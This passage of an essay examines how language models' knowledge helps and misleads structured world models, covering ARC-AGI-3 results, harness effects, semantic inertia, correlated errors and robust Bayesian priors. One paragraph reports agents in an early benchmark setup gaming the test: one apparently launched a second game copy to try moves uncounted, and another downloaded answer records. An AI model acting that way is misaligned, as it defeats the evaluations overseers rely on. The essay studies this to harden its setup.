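Changing a rule separates the two more clearly, as with the breaking keys in the corridor example or the teleporters that WorldCoder learned about in Sokoban. A model that only recalls the ordinary rules will predict wrongly until the data correct it, but this tests transfer only for the changed rule.

The most demanding option is to invent the whole environment, as Lehrach and colleagues did for two of their board games. But once the rules of an invented game are public, later models can train on them, so a lasting test has to keep most of its games hidden.

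### How ARC-AGI-3 is designed

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and how to win. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

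The designers tried to remove anything a player might know in advance, except what they call core knowledge. They used no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". Core knowledge includes the ideas that objects persist and collide, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The designers also tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the other games in the set. In practice, they considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

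These choices make ARC-AGI-3 a test of domains absent from the training text. It isn't designed to test domains that contradict the text, since objects in the games behave in broadly sensible ways.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them could finish. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is therefore about the group as a whole, and many individuals failed some games. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

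The score measures how efficiently a player learns. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

where "human actions" is roughly the median among the people who finished that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last a weight of 5/15. Suppose an agent matches the human figure on the first level, needs twice as many actions on the second and third, and never finishes the fourth. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%. Matching the human figure on all three levels would have earned 40%. A level score can go slightly above 1, but a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

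Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason and run code without using any. This gives an advantage to an agent that can test its plans in an accurate world model before it moves.

The designers published 25 of the games as a demonstration. They use another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, and reserve the last 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. The foundation doesn't release the hidden games for general academic use, so studies such as *Schema* (2026), on agents that infer programs, have to rely on the public ones.

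### Scores since March 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, at 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. In a game with six levels, finishing only the easy first level at a human pace earns 4.8%, so a score of 0.5% is equivalent to doing that in about one game in ten. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both below that of Opus 4.6.

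The foundation's explanation for such low scores was that language models, unlike people, reason well only in domains their training covers. Two other findings suggested that unfamiliar rules were only part of the difficulty.

*DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of discovery games played in text, recreated five public ARC-AGI-3 games, copying their logic as closely as possible but replacing the grids with short strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without being told the rules. The comparison with its 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3 is rough, because the public games are easier, some of the spatial logic was lost in the change to text, and completing a level is easier than completing it efficiently. Even so, the model could evidently discover unfamiliar rules when it didn't have to infer them from a picture.

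The other finding concerned the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair.

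ARC Prize now labels results by harness. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both on the semi-private games, from September 2026:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
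|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, and the runs cost less. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for models released a few months apart.

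Later scores are close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon in October, then 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. It doesn't name the harness for each result, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* allows either harness, so these figures shouldn't be compared with Astra's 62.7%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2's perfect score required the provider's adapter.

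Astra's runs also show that training had given the language model a general ability to build a structured model from observations, even in a domain it had no facts about. This is a different kind of help from a prior on a coefficient or a causal arrow. Astra's notes described each game in an improvised shorthand that recorded objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans. One line, for example, listed the order in which to lengthen and shorten several coloured mechanisms. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote one program each for finding its way through a maze, combat and moving guards, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

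These results contradict the foundation's earlier claim that reasoning doesn't extend to new domains, unless the models had practised on similar games. The semi-private games are hidden, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions, though the foundation accepts a small risk of leaks because companies' servers process the games during testing. It is harder to rule out practice on artificial look-alikes, which can't be detected from scores alone. ARC Prize regards Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation but not as proof of general intelligence. It notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, which makes them much simpler than an office full of people.

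The ability is also far from universal. Inkling 2 Small, a model from November 2026, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which dates from 2019, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Muse Spark Open scored 89.0% and 0.42% on the same two tests. ARC-AGI-3 is harder in several ways, so contamination may not explain the whole gap. But a builder using a smaller model can't assume that its results on older puzzles will carry over to unfamiliar environments.

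### Agents that write a program of the game

The leaderboard compares language models and doesn't show whether an explicit program helps them. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build an agent that writes such a program. The agent starts with only empty templates for the game's rules, its display and a planner. It then follows the usual loop of drafting, testing and revising a Python program. The test, replay verification, runs the agent's recorded actions through the program and checks that the predicted frames match the recorded ones. The agent also simplifies the program by replacing special cases with shared rules. When it carries out a plan in the real game, it stops if a prediction fails.

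Simplification acts as a rough prior over programs. Many programs can fit a short record, and one with a few general rules is more likely to work on the next level than one with an exception for every surprise. However, the agent is only asked repeatedly to tidy the code and doesn't calculate probabilities.

The agent played each of the 25 public games once, carrying nothing over from one game to the next. With GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, it solved 15 games completely and averaged 58.1%. With GPT-5.4, it solved eight and averaged 41.3%. Outages and usage limits cut short seven of GPT-5.5's ten unsolved games, so its result may be slightly too low. Results also varied a lot between runs. On one game, the agent scored 100% with GPT-5.4 but only 57.8% with the generally stronger GPT-5.5. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes settled on a wrong model of a game too early and kept refining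 it.

The study also found contamination that did not come from training text. In an early version of the setup, one agent seems to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves without having them counted. Another appears to have found out which game it was playing and downloaded a record of results. Hidden test data offer little protection if an agent can look up the answers during the test. Rodionov discarded all results from the early versions. In the final setup, he removed every mention of ARC and of the games' names, blocked general internet access and prevented second copies.

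### Does the program itself help?

The first agent combined a program, simplification and verification, so we can't tell from its scores which part mattered. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions on the same public games. The textual version had to maintain a written description of the game. The executable version also had to maintain a program and planning code. The simplified version added the requests to simplify, and the verified version added replay verification, fixed templates and checking tools. All four could run Python, so even the textual version could write short throwaway scripts.

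The table gives average scores in per cent:

| Language model and reasoning effort | Textual | Executable | Simplified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The verified version performed best every time, but with GPT-5.5 the textual version beat the plain executable version at both effort levels. Maintaining a program takes time, and an unchecked program can mislead the planner. Simplification helped in every setting except the weakest. Rodionov had expected that repeated rewriting might damage a model the agent had not yet got right.

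Some of these differences are small enough to come from a single game. At the highest setting, the verified version scored 4.8% on a game that the simplified version solved perfectly. A perfect score there would have raised the verified version's average by 3.8 points, more than its lead over the textual version. The consistent ranking is better evidence than any one gap, because if all four versions were equally good, the same one would have a 1 in 64 chance of coming first in all four settings.

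The verified version's advantage may not come from replay verification alone, because the templates and tools could also have helped. It also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the textual version, weighted by price. Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 usually made more difference than switching between the textual and verified versions.

Rodionov then repeated the comparison between the textual and verified versions with GPT-5.6 Sol, using a slightly improved setup. At extra high effort, the verified version completed all 183 levels and scored 99.0%, while the textual version missed five levels and scored 92.3%. At maximum effort, both completed every level, with the verified version scoring 98.8% and the textual version 96.0%. The textual version took 41% fewer actions in total than the human figures and used less than a third as many tokens as the verified version. A maintained program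 was therefore no longer necessary for this model on these games.

### Were these games new to the models?

All 25 games are public and were released before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the training data for both models may include the games or discussions of them. Removing the names makes recall less likely, but a model could still recognise a game from its appearance.

GPT-5.6 Sol's other scores help a little in judging how serious this is. On the official harness, it scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The gap could reflect familiarity with the public games, but it could equally mean that they are easier. The 13.3% is more informative, because a model that had simply memorised solutions would probably score higher on the same games in any setup. Memory might still have helped an agent with more time and better tools, so this is only weak evidence against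 recall.

GPT-5.4 was already available when the benchmark came out, so its training is much less likely to have included the games. With this model, the verified version led by 39.2% to 34.2% and by 53.7% to 40.7%. This is therefore Rodionov's best evidence that explicit, tested programs help with unfamiliar rules, though it comes from one run per game and an older language model.

A test on games hidden from the developers would be more convincing, especially for a system built with particular games in mind. The ARC Prize Foundation learned this when it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but left it at 0% on another.

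The foundation's 2026 competition used fully private games. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and all the winning systems can run offline, which removes the risk of leaks through companies' servers. The runner-up finished 1.40 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Both teams designed their systems for this benchmark, so the results show that such systems can learn new games of a known type but don't show that they could learn any new domain. Tufa Labs had also won an interim prize in the summer with an entry that ARC Prize describes as a small open-source language model that writes and runs Python as it plays. If the final entry worked similarly, its result would be good evidence that code-writing agents can handle games that neither they nor their builders have seen.

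## What errors come over from the language model?

A language model's general knowledge helps it in a new domain but can also mislead it. The language model's errors enter a structured model in five main ways, and the office robot's model could contain all of them.

| Error | How it enters | Example in the robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| False or outdated fact | The training text is wrong or old | A program uses the speed of a lift that the owner has since replaced |
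| Fact true on average but not here | The language model describes a typical case | A prior favours the kitchen, but this office keeps its toaster in the post room |
| Analogy to the wrong domain | The new domain looks like a familiar one | A program makes the lift run to a timetable, like a bus |
| Missing variable | The draft leaves out a cause | A causal graph has no variable for the deliveries that block the lift |
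| Unjustified confidence | The stated spread is too narrow | A prior puts the lunchtime delay at 1.5 minutes with a standard deviation of 0.2, when it is really 3 |

The categories overlap. For instance, a reversed causal arrow can come from a false statement in the training text or from an analogy with another kind of building. But the categories need different remedies. Better training text would correct the error about the lift's speed, but the robot could not learn from any general text where this office keeps its toaster.

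### Outdated facts and typical facts

Letting a language model look up facts doesn't reliably correct its errors. In a preliminary experiment, Hobor and colleagues gave language models web search before asking them for population statistics. The weaker models' estimates improved modestly, but the already accurate models' estimates got worse. The models also did well on commonly discussed topics but poorly on specialised health data, where a builder might most want help.

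A fact that is usually true is harder to deal with, because one observation against it proves little. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small language models that they trained from scratch on 9 million simple text games, so they knew exactly what prior the training text contained. In these games, a key normally opens a chest but fails 20% of the time by bad luck. A few chests have a changed lock, which the key never opens, and the player needs another tool, such as a hammer. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability of a changed lock after k failures is

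0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

which is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The trained models gave the hammer 22% and 56%, so they had learned almost exactly the right balance.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models only for winning. The hammer's share fell to 10% after one failure, when trying the key again is the better choice, and rose to 77% after two, when switching to the hammer is better. This worked only if players had switched often enough in the original games. When they switched in at most one in 232 such decisions, the models learned to switch in none of 90 training runs and became even less likely to try the hammer. At the one-in-232 rate, four to eight times as much training taught them to switch in 15 of 20 runs. These are tiny models in a very simple world, but companies also train commercial language models by reinforcement learning,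 so how rigidly one of those models applies a typical rule may depend on how often its training rewarded an exception.

### Taking one game for another

In May 2026, ARC Prize published an analysis of 160 runs in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 played the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

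Both models repeatedly explained unfamiliar games in terms of ones they knew, including Breakout, Tetris and Sokoban. For example, in ls20, a game about key combinations, GPT-5.5 wrote that "it could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle", as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports. GPT-5.5 then used moves on the wrong mechanics and scored 0%. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a picture, but GPT-5.5 reasoned about falling sand and Flood-It, a colour-filling puzzle.

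Guessing from appearance is a reasonable way to start, and GPT-5.5's remark about Breakout was tentative, but acting on the guess for too long caused harm. In a structured model, a wrong analogy can do more damage than a wrong number because it determines which variables the model has. A program drafted as Breakout has variables for a ball and a paddle, so if the game is about keys, adjusting the ball's speed won't correct the model.

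An early success can also hide the mistake. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking the targets and never recovered.

A more common problem than false analogies was that the models noticed what an action did but failed to work out how it fitted into the game. In cd82, Opus had discovered how to turn and dip the container by its sixth step, but it never combined the two actions to copy the picture. ARC Prize doesn't give a count for either problem.

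The test conditions may have made the models look worse than they were. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it in a separate mode that asked for more explicit descriptions. That request may have encouraged comparisons with known games. OpenAI later blamed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's similar confusion on the official harness, though that explanation favors its own model.

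Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since risen to nearly 100%. A newer ARC Prize analysis, from September 2026, covers GPT-6 Astra's replays. With the harness that preserves its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it probably didn't spend long acting as if it were playing a different game. But the analysis doesn't include a count of Astra's false analogies, so Astra may still make them but drop them sooner.

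### When a familiar word outweighs the stated rule

The ARC-AGI-3 players had to discover the rules, but a language model can also go wrong when it is told a rule that contradicts what a word usually implies. *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "semantic inertia" and measures it with Baba Is You, the puzzle game with movable rules that TheoryCoder also learned.

They prepared 45 situations with rules such as "lava is safe" or "wall is you", which means that the player controls the wall. In each one, they identified a move that follows from the rule and a move that follows from the word's usual meaning. They then calculated

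ΔP = P(move that follows the rule) − P(move that follows the usual meaning)

If a model gives these moves probabilities of 35% and 53%, ΔP is −0.18. A negative value means the move that fits the usual meaning is more probable. Each model received the rules once in English and once as code, where each rule assigns a value to a name. The table gives the average ΔP for three model sizes in each family.

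| Family | Parameters, in billions | Rules in words | Rules in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1, 8, 70 | −0.10, −0.16, −0.18 | 0.09, 0.22, 0.29 |
| Qwen | 0.6, 8, 32 | 0.48, 0.17, 0.09 | 0.10, 0.16, 0.25 |
| Pythia | 0.16, 1.4, 12 | 0.16, 0.03, −0.11 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.18 |

In every family, larger models did worse with words and better with code. Xu and colleagues propose that larger models have stronger associations with words like "lava", and that code suppresses these associations. This fits the figures, but replacing "lava" with an invented word would test it more directly. The pattern also varies more between models than the main Llama 3 result suggests. The Qwen models favoured the rule in both formats, and the smallest one did much better with words than with code. Between the two larger Llama models, the decline with words is only 0.03, which is very little for 45 situations.

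The researchers' remedy is to train a model on pairs of identical scenes with opposite rules. In one scene "wall is stop" applies and in the other "wall is pass", and each comes with a correct program for its rule. Training minimises

loss = −log P(program A | scene, rule A) − 2 log P(program B | scene, rule B)

where rule A is the usual one and rule B contradicts it. Suppose a network ignores the rule and looks only at the scene. Because the two scenes are identical, it has to give program A the same probability both times, and likewise program B. The best it can do is one third for A and two thirds for B, for a loss of 1.91. A network that uses the rule can bring the loss close to zero, so training pushes the network to depend on the rule.

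Xu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on about 600 paired examples. In the test, the model wrote a program for the current rules, and a planner used it to choose moves. The table shows how many levels each method solved.

| Method | Usual rules | Contradictory rules | Rules that change during the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, choosing moves | 58% | 13% | 8% |
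| Gemini 3 Pro, choosing moves | 62% | 13% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a script to solve the level | 71% | 31% | 28% |
| TheoryCoder with GPT-4o | 62% | 53% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 89% | 60% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, training on opposite rules | 93% | 76% | 62% |
| People | 96% | 82% | 78% |

The comparison between the two Qwen versions is the most informative. The version trained on opposite rules solved two more of the 45 levels with usual rules than the other, seven more of the 45 with contradictory rules, and seven more of the 50 with changing rules. The gain is largest where inertia should matter most, although the samples are small. The model also solved 72% of levels with new combinations such as "wall is melt", against 48% for the much larger Qwen 72B. Claude and Gemini weren't trained on these puzzles and had no planner, so their lower scores don't show that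 they had more inertia.

The method needs pairs of scenes with opposite rules, which a program can easily generate for a puzzle. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs could be expensive to collect in more natural settings, such as hospitals.

The models tested are also old by now. The measurement of ΔP used only open models, and the newest models tested on the puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol has completed the first stages of Baba Is You, which suggests progress but doesn't measure inertia.

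### Causes that the draft leaves out

A missing variable is hard to notice because the fitted model attributes its effect to other variables. Suppose a delivery adds 2 minutes to a lift journey, deliveries come on 60% of Fridays and 10% of other days, and Fridays otherwise make no difference. If a language model's draft has no variable for deliveries, the fitted model will attribute (0.6 − 0.1) × 2 = 1 extra minute to Fridays. Data from more journeys will make this estimate more precise but won't correct it. The model will predict average journey times well while the delivery schedule stays the same, but not if deliveries move to Tuesdays.

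*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find such hidden causes in 22 simulated worlds with altered laws of physics. The prompt warned that the laws might differ from ours. The agent placed particles, observed how they moved, and then submitted a program for the law and a written explanation. To pass, the agent needed a program that predicted new paths with an error below 10% of their variance, and an explanation that earned at least 90% of the marks from another language model using a human-written marking scheme.

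The strongest of eleven models passed only about half of the worlds. The models consistently failed when they had to discover something hidden, such as an unseen type of particle or an extra dimension. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, so a good fit did not guarantee that a model had found the cause.

To find a missing cause, an agent has to take failed predictions seriously, and agents often don't. Wiemann and colleagues cite an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues, which found that agents in eight scientific domains ignored evidence in 68% of their reasoning traces and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%.

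### How a biased prior becomes a clinical coefficient

Unjustified confidence makes other errors harder to correct. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 minutes, as in the earlier lift examples, the first table's prior of 1.5 minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.2, carries as much weight as 4²/0.2² = 400 journeys. After 16 journeys that average 3 minutes, the estimate would be only 1.56 minutes.

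Epstein and colleagues suggest that language models are overconfident because they behave as if they were sampling only from the middle of the distribution they have inferred. If a model sampled only from the middle two thirds of an accurate distribution, its 99% intervals would contain the true value 0.99 × 2/3 = 66% of the time, close to the measured 65%.

A language model's medical priors can make predictions worse even when the subject is well known. Zou and Liu asked two language models for priors on a breast cancer dataset and tested them with 20 cases, using log-loss, a score that penalises confident wrong predictions. Compared with a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Claude Opus 4.7's prior lowered the log-loss from 0.279 to 0.247, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's raised it by 16%.

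Zou and Liu also warn that priors can contain associations that reflect historical discrimination. They didn't measure this, but an invented example shows how it could affect a coefficient. Suppose that 20% of men and 15% of women in some group have heart disease, and that doctors miss a tenth of the men's cases and a third of the women's. The records then show rates of 18% and 10%. In a logistic regression with sex as the only feature, the coefficient for being male is the difference in log-odds:

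- from the true rates, log(0.20/0.80) − log(0.15/0.85) = 0.35
- from the records, log(0.18/0.82) − log(0.10/0.90) = 0.68.

A language model trained on articles about recorded cases might well return a prior mean of 0.68. This gives men about twice the odds of women, when the true ratio is about 1.4. The sign is correct, so checking only the sign would miss the error. A hospital using the model would estimate a typical woman's risk at 10% instead of 15%.

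The hospital's own data might not reveal the problem either, because its doctors may miss the same cases. One safeguard that Zou and Liu tested accepts an elicited prior only if

|prior mean − estimate from the data| ≤ |estimate from the data|

If the hospital's records give an estimate of 0.60, the difference is only 0.08, so the biased prior passes. Hiding the feature names would remove the useful knowledge along with the bias. Zou and Liu therefore advise against using elicited priors for coefficients that affect fairness unless someone who knows the domain has examined the reasons the language model gave for them.

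### Why models from the same source fail together

Comparing several structured models may not reveal their errors if the same language model wrote them all. Suppose the building's owner has one language model write a regression, a causal graph and a program, and each has a 10% chance of including the false assumption that the east door needs no badge. If the errors were independent, all three would contain the mistake only 0.1% of the time. If the mistake comes from a single error in what the language model learned about office doors, all three would contain it 10% of the time, and their agreement would be no evidence that the assumption is true. A fleet of robots in different buildings could also share an error like this and all fail on the same day.

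A standard formula shows why averaging 20 answers didn't help in Zou and Liu's tests. If K answers have errors of the same size, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is worth

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.95, typical of those tests, 20 answers are worth 1.05.

Changing the language model helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of the agreement may come from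 the questions, since a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key could affect every model.

The models in that study are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote didn't show which one.

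These results are for factual questions, and errors in drafted graphs or programs may behave differently. For regression priors, Zou and Liu traced much of the correlation between different models' errors to a shared tendency to report overall associations instead of separate effects. When they removed this part of the error on the Californian housing data, the correlations fell from at least 0.96 to between 0.09 and 0.78.

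Shared errors also make one language model a poor judge of another's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because wrong answers they shared with it were marked correct. The overstatement was often larger when the models came from the same company. If one language model drafts a world model and a second reviews it, the second is therefore likely to miss some of the errors that both learned from similar text.

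## How much evidence does it take to correct a wrong prior?

If other language models tend to miss the same errors, correcting those errors requires data about the domain itself. How much data this takes depends more on how narrow the prior is than on how far it is from the truth.

Suppose a language model assumes that office workers leave the building for lunch and predicts that lift journeys will be 2 minutes shorter than usual. In this building they are 2 minutes longer, and individual journeys vary with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the robot's recorded journeys average exactly 2 extra minutes, however many it records. By the update formula from the first section, n journeys leave an error of

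remaining error = 4 × k / (k + n), where k = 4²/t²

Here 4 is the distance between the prior mean of −2 and the truth, t is the prior's spread, and k is the number of journeys the prior is equivalent to.

| Prior spread | Worth in journeys | Journeys to bring the estimate to 0 | Journeys to bring it to 1.5 | Journeys until the 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 64 | 448 | about 1,000 |
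| 2 | 4 | 4 | 28 | 1 |

Both priors start from the same wrong estimate, but the one with a quarter of the spread takes sixteen times as much data to correct. After 64 journeys, it gives an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.35, which understates the error because the true value is more than five standard deviations away.

A better guess doesn't make up for too narrow a spread. A prior with a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5 is half as far from the truth as the worse guess with a spread of 2, but it needs 192 journeys to reach 1.5, almost seven times as many. Halving the spread quadruples the data needed, while doubling the distance to the truth only slightly more than doubles it. The narrow intervals that language models tend to give are therefore a more serious problem than their moderately wrong centres.

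### When no amount of data is enough

A prior probability that is tiny but above zero is easy to correct. If a hypothesis starts at one in a million, and each observation is twice as probable under it as under its rival, 20 observations bring it to better than even odds. No amount of evidence can correct a prior of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data under the hypothesis, which always gives zero.

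A prior can give some possibilities zero probability without anyone noticing. Suppose the language model outputs the claim that lunchtime can only shorten journeys, and the builder turns this into a prior that allows only negative effects on journey time. If lunchtime actually lengthens them, the estimate will rise towards zero as the robot records more journeys, but it can never become positive. Forbidding a causal arrow has the same effect, because it gives zero probability to every graph that contains the arrow.

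The builder can also exclude something by never proposing it, as with the missing variable for deliveries. Systems that search through drafts can't select a program until the language model writes it, however well the program would fit the data.

For variables that someone has at least listed, statisticians have a standard remedy, the "spike-and-slab" prior, which *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) presents as a mixture of two parts:

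p(β) = (1 − π) × (spike at zero) + π × (slab over other values)

Here β is the variable's coefficient. If the language model rates the weather as irrelevant to lift journeys, the builder can set π to 0.05 instead of deleting the variable, so the variable can still come into use if the data support it. This doesn't work for a variable that nobody has listed. The builder can only look for patterns in the world model's errors, such as journeys that fall into two groups about 2 minutes apart, and then ask people or the language model what might explain them.

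### Making a prior easier to discard

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they use results from earlier trials, since the earlier patients may differ from the new ones. A common safeguard is to mix the informative prior with a vague one:

p(θ) = w × p_LM(θ) + (1 − w) × p_vague(θ)

Here p_LM is the language model's prior and w is its share. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) interprets the vague part's share as the probability that the outside information is irrelevant to the current case. For the robot, that is the probability that general knowledge of lifts doesn't apply to this lift.

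The data then change the shares. As Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025) show in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*,

w′ / (1 − w′) = w / (1 − w) × p(D | LM prior) / p(D | vague prior)

where w′ is the new share. The last ratio is the Bayes factor that Capstick and colleagues proposed. With normal priors it is easy to calculate, because each prior predicts that the average of n journeys will follow a normal distribution with variance t² + 4²/n around the prior's mean.

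Suppose the builder gives 90% of the weight to the narrow prior (mean −2, spread 0.5) and the other 10% to a vague prior (mean 0, spread 4) that carries as much information as one journey. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2024) describes this width as a common proposal for data of this kind.

| Journeys | Share of the language model's prior | Estimate with the mixture | Estimate with the narrow prior alone |
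|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | −1.80 | −2.00 |
| 4 | 77% | −0.98 | −1.76 |
| 8 | 45% | 0.28 | −1.56 |
| 16 | 6% | 1.70 | −1.20 |
| 28 | 0.3% | 1.92 | −0.78 |

The mixture's estimate passes 0 after 8 journeys instead of 64, and 1.5 after 14 instead of 448. This is because a single normal prior always compromises between its mean and the data, while the mixture can drop the language model's guess almost entirely. The mixture also does little harm when the guess is right. If the first four journeys had averaged 2 minutes shorter than usual, the guess's share would have risen to 96% and the estimate would have been −1.98.

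After 8 journeys, the posterior has one hump near −1.6 and another near 1.8. The average of 0.28 falls between them, where there is little probability. Weru and colleagues regard two strong humps as a sign of an unresolved conflict between prior and data. The robot should record more journeys instead of planning with 0.28.

Making the vague part extremely wide can disable the safeguard. If the spread is 4,000 minutes instead of 4, the language model's wrong prior still has a 98% share after 16 journeys. A prior spread over thousands of minutes gives almost no probability to any particular result, so even a bad guess predicts the data better. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. Ratta and colleagues show that the width and the share have to be set together. In the lift example, reducing the language model's initial share from 90% to 0.9% makes the very wide version behave almost like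 the original one. They see an advantage in using a wide vague part with an adjusted share, because its centre then hardly matters.

A simpler method weakens the prior by raising it to a power α between 0 and 1:

p_α(θ) ∝ p(θ)^α

For a normal prior, this keeps the mean and divides the variance by α, so a prior worth k journeys becomes worth αk. With α = 0.1, the narrow prior counts for 6.4 journeys, and the estimate passes 0 after 7 journeys and 1.5 after 45. The intervals that Hobor and colleagues collected suggested that even the best language model's priors might warrant about an eleventh of their stated weight (α = 0.09).

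Trial statisticians usually apply the power to the data from an earlier study. A language model doesn't provide its data separately, so the builder has to apply the power to the finished prior. A fixed power weakens good priors as much as bad ones, so the builder may also want to add a vague component to the prior, which gains weight when the data conflict with the rest. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) describes combining a power with a vague component as usual practice in trials.

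### Checking a prior before fitting the model

A builder can test a prior's predictions before using it. The first test, which requires no data, is to draw effects from the prior, simulate some lunchtime journeys and ask someone who knows the building whether the journeys look plausible.

Once data arrive, the builder can compare them with the range that the prior predicts. For the average of 16 journeys, the narrow prior predicts −2 with a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 1) = 1.12. The observed average of 2 is 3.6 standard deviations away, and the chance of a result at least that far away in either direction is about 1 in 3,000. With a prior spread of 2, the same result is only 1.8 standard deviations away and doesn't suggest a problem, because the wider prior allows for large errors. The check has little power when data are scarce. After four journeys, a result at least as extreme as the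 observed one still has a 5% chance under the narrow prior.

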